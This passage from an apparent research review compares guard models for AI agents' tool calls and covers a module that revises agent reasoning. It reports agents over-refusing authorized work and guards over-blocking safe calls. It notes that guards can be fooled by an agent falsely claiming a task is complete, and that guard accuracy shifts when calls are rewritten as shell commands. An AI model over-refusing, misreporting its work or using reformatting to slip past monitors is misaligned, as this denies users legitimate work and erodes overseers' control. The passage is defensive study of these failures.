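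The general-purpose models at the bottom of the table barely changed, while four of the five specialized guards blocked far more safe calls. TS-Guard's result is more informative than those of Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which normally judge plans or whole runs and already did poorly on the original calls. In shell form, TS-Guard also caught more unsafe calls, up from about 88% to about 95%. On the log-odds measures used earlier, its discrimination fell from about 4.5 to 3.8 and its caution level rose by about 1.2, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger interpret the change as a loss of discrimination rather than extra caution.

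StepGuard's developers trained it on different actions in the same context, which may explain its stability. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five specialized guards are too few to show which property matters.

Many guards also rely on the agent's own explanation. Without it, AgentDoG blocked 11.9 percentage points more of the safe calls, while Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3.2 points fewer. If an agent wrongly says that a copy is complete, a guard that reads this explanation might make the same mistake, though the experiment didn't test that.

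A parser of about 40 lines removes the effect by turning the commands back into structured calls. This works because the rewritten commands all follow a simple pattern. The parser wouldn't be enough for `rm -rf "$HOME"`, whose target depends on the session.

### Revising the agent's reasoning

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a module that revises the short reasoning the agent writes before each action. The agent, which is itself unchanged, then writes its action from the revised reasoning. They trained the module to preserve reasoning that was safe and useful, redirect reasoning that led to a forbidden action, and correct refusals of authorized work.

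Across ten combinations of model and agent program, the module raised completion of the risky-sounding authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of the routine-sounding unauthorized actions by 5.4 points. Seven of the ten improved on both measures, which a change in caution alone couldn't produce.

With GPT-5.5, completion of authorized tasks rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, while blocking of routine-sounding unauthorized tasks stayed at 99.5%. However, its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the other three kinds must have dropped by about five points each on average.

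An untrained version of the module raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7% but lowered its blocking rate to 87.6%, so the training mattered. GuardAgent writes code to block unsafe calls, which can't help with a task the agent has already refused. It lowered completion to 18.2% and raised blocking to 99.9%.

The module has no facts that the agent lacks. It reads the task, the tool names, and the earlier reasoning and results, but not the arguments of any call. It could help an agent that overlooked a report of a failed copy, but not one that never received the report. It also could not catch an agent that reasons correctly about an invoice for 4,800 and then writes 48000 as the argument. Yang and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, because the result depends on what the agent and the environment do next.

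### Enforcing rules or training the model

The case for enforcement is strongest when the deciding fact is in a database or file system and can change at any moment. A program can read the current value when the action runs, and enforcing the rule doesn't make the agent more reluctant in other contexts. A bank's software can also add up the day's transfers more reliably than a language model. Training the agent on the transfer limit is still useful, but mainly to reduce the number of attempts that the software would block.

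However, someone has to write each rule and foresee which facts will matter. The products in Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories already had approval checks, but those checks missed cases such as a script that changed after approval. Many of an owner's wishes are also hard to turn into variables. For example, the instruction "Clear the old exports, but keep anything the accountant still needs" doesn't specify any paths.

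A trained agent can read that sentence, look through the folder and ask the accountant. But training only makes mistakes less likely, and showing that a serious mistake is very rare takes thousands of test runs. In the matched-pair test by Chen and colleagues, the three most responsive models were far better at following explicit rules than at responding to an action's effects. Programs can often enforce explicit rules, so it makes sense to concentrate training on effects and on requests that are hard to formalize.

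For the office agent, the bank should enforce payment limits and approvals, and the deletion tool should resolve links and block deletion of live data. Training should teach the agent to check before irreversible calls and to act on what it finds. When a service rejects a call, it should return the reason as a tool result. This puts the deciding fact in the history, where the agent can respond to it and the trainer can use it to build matched pairs.
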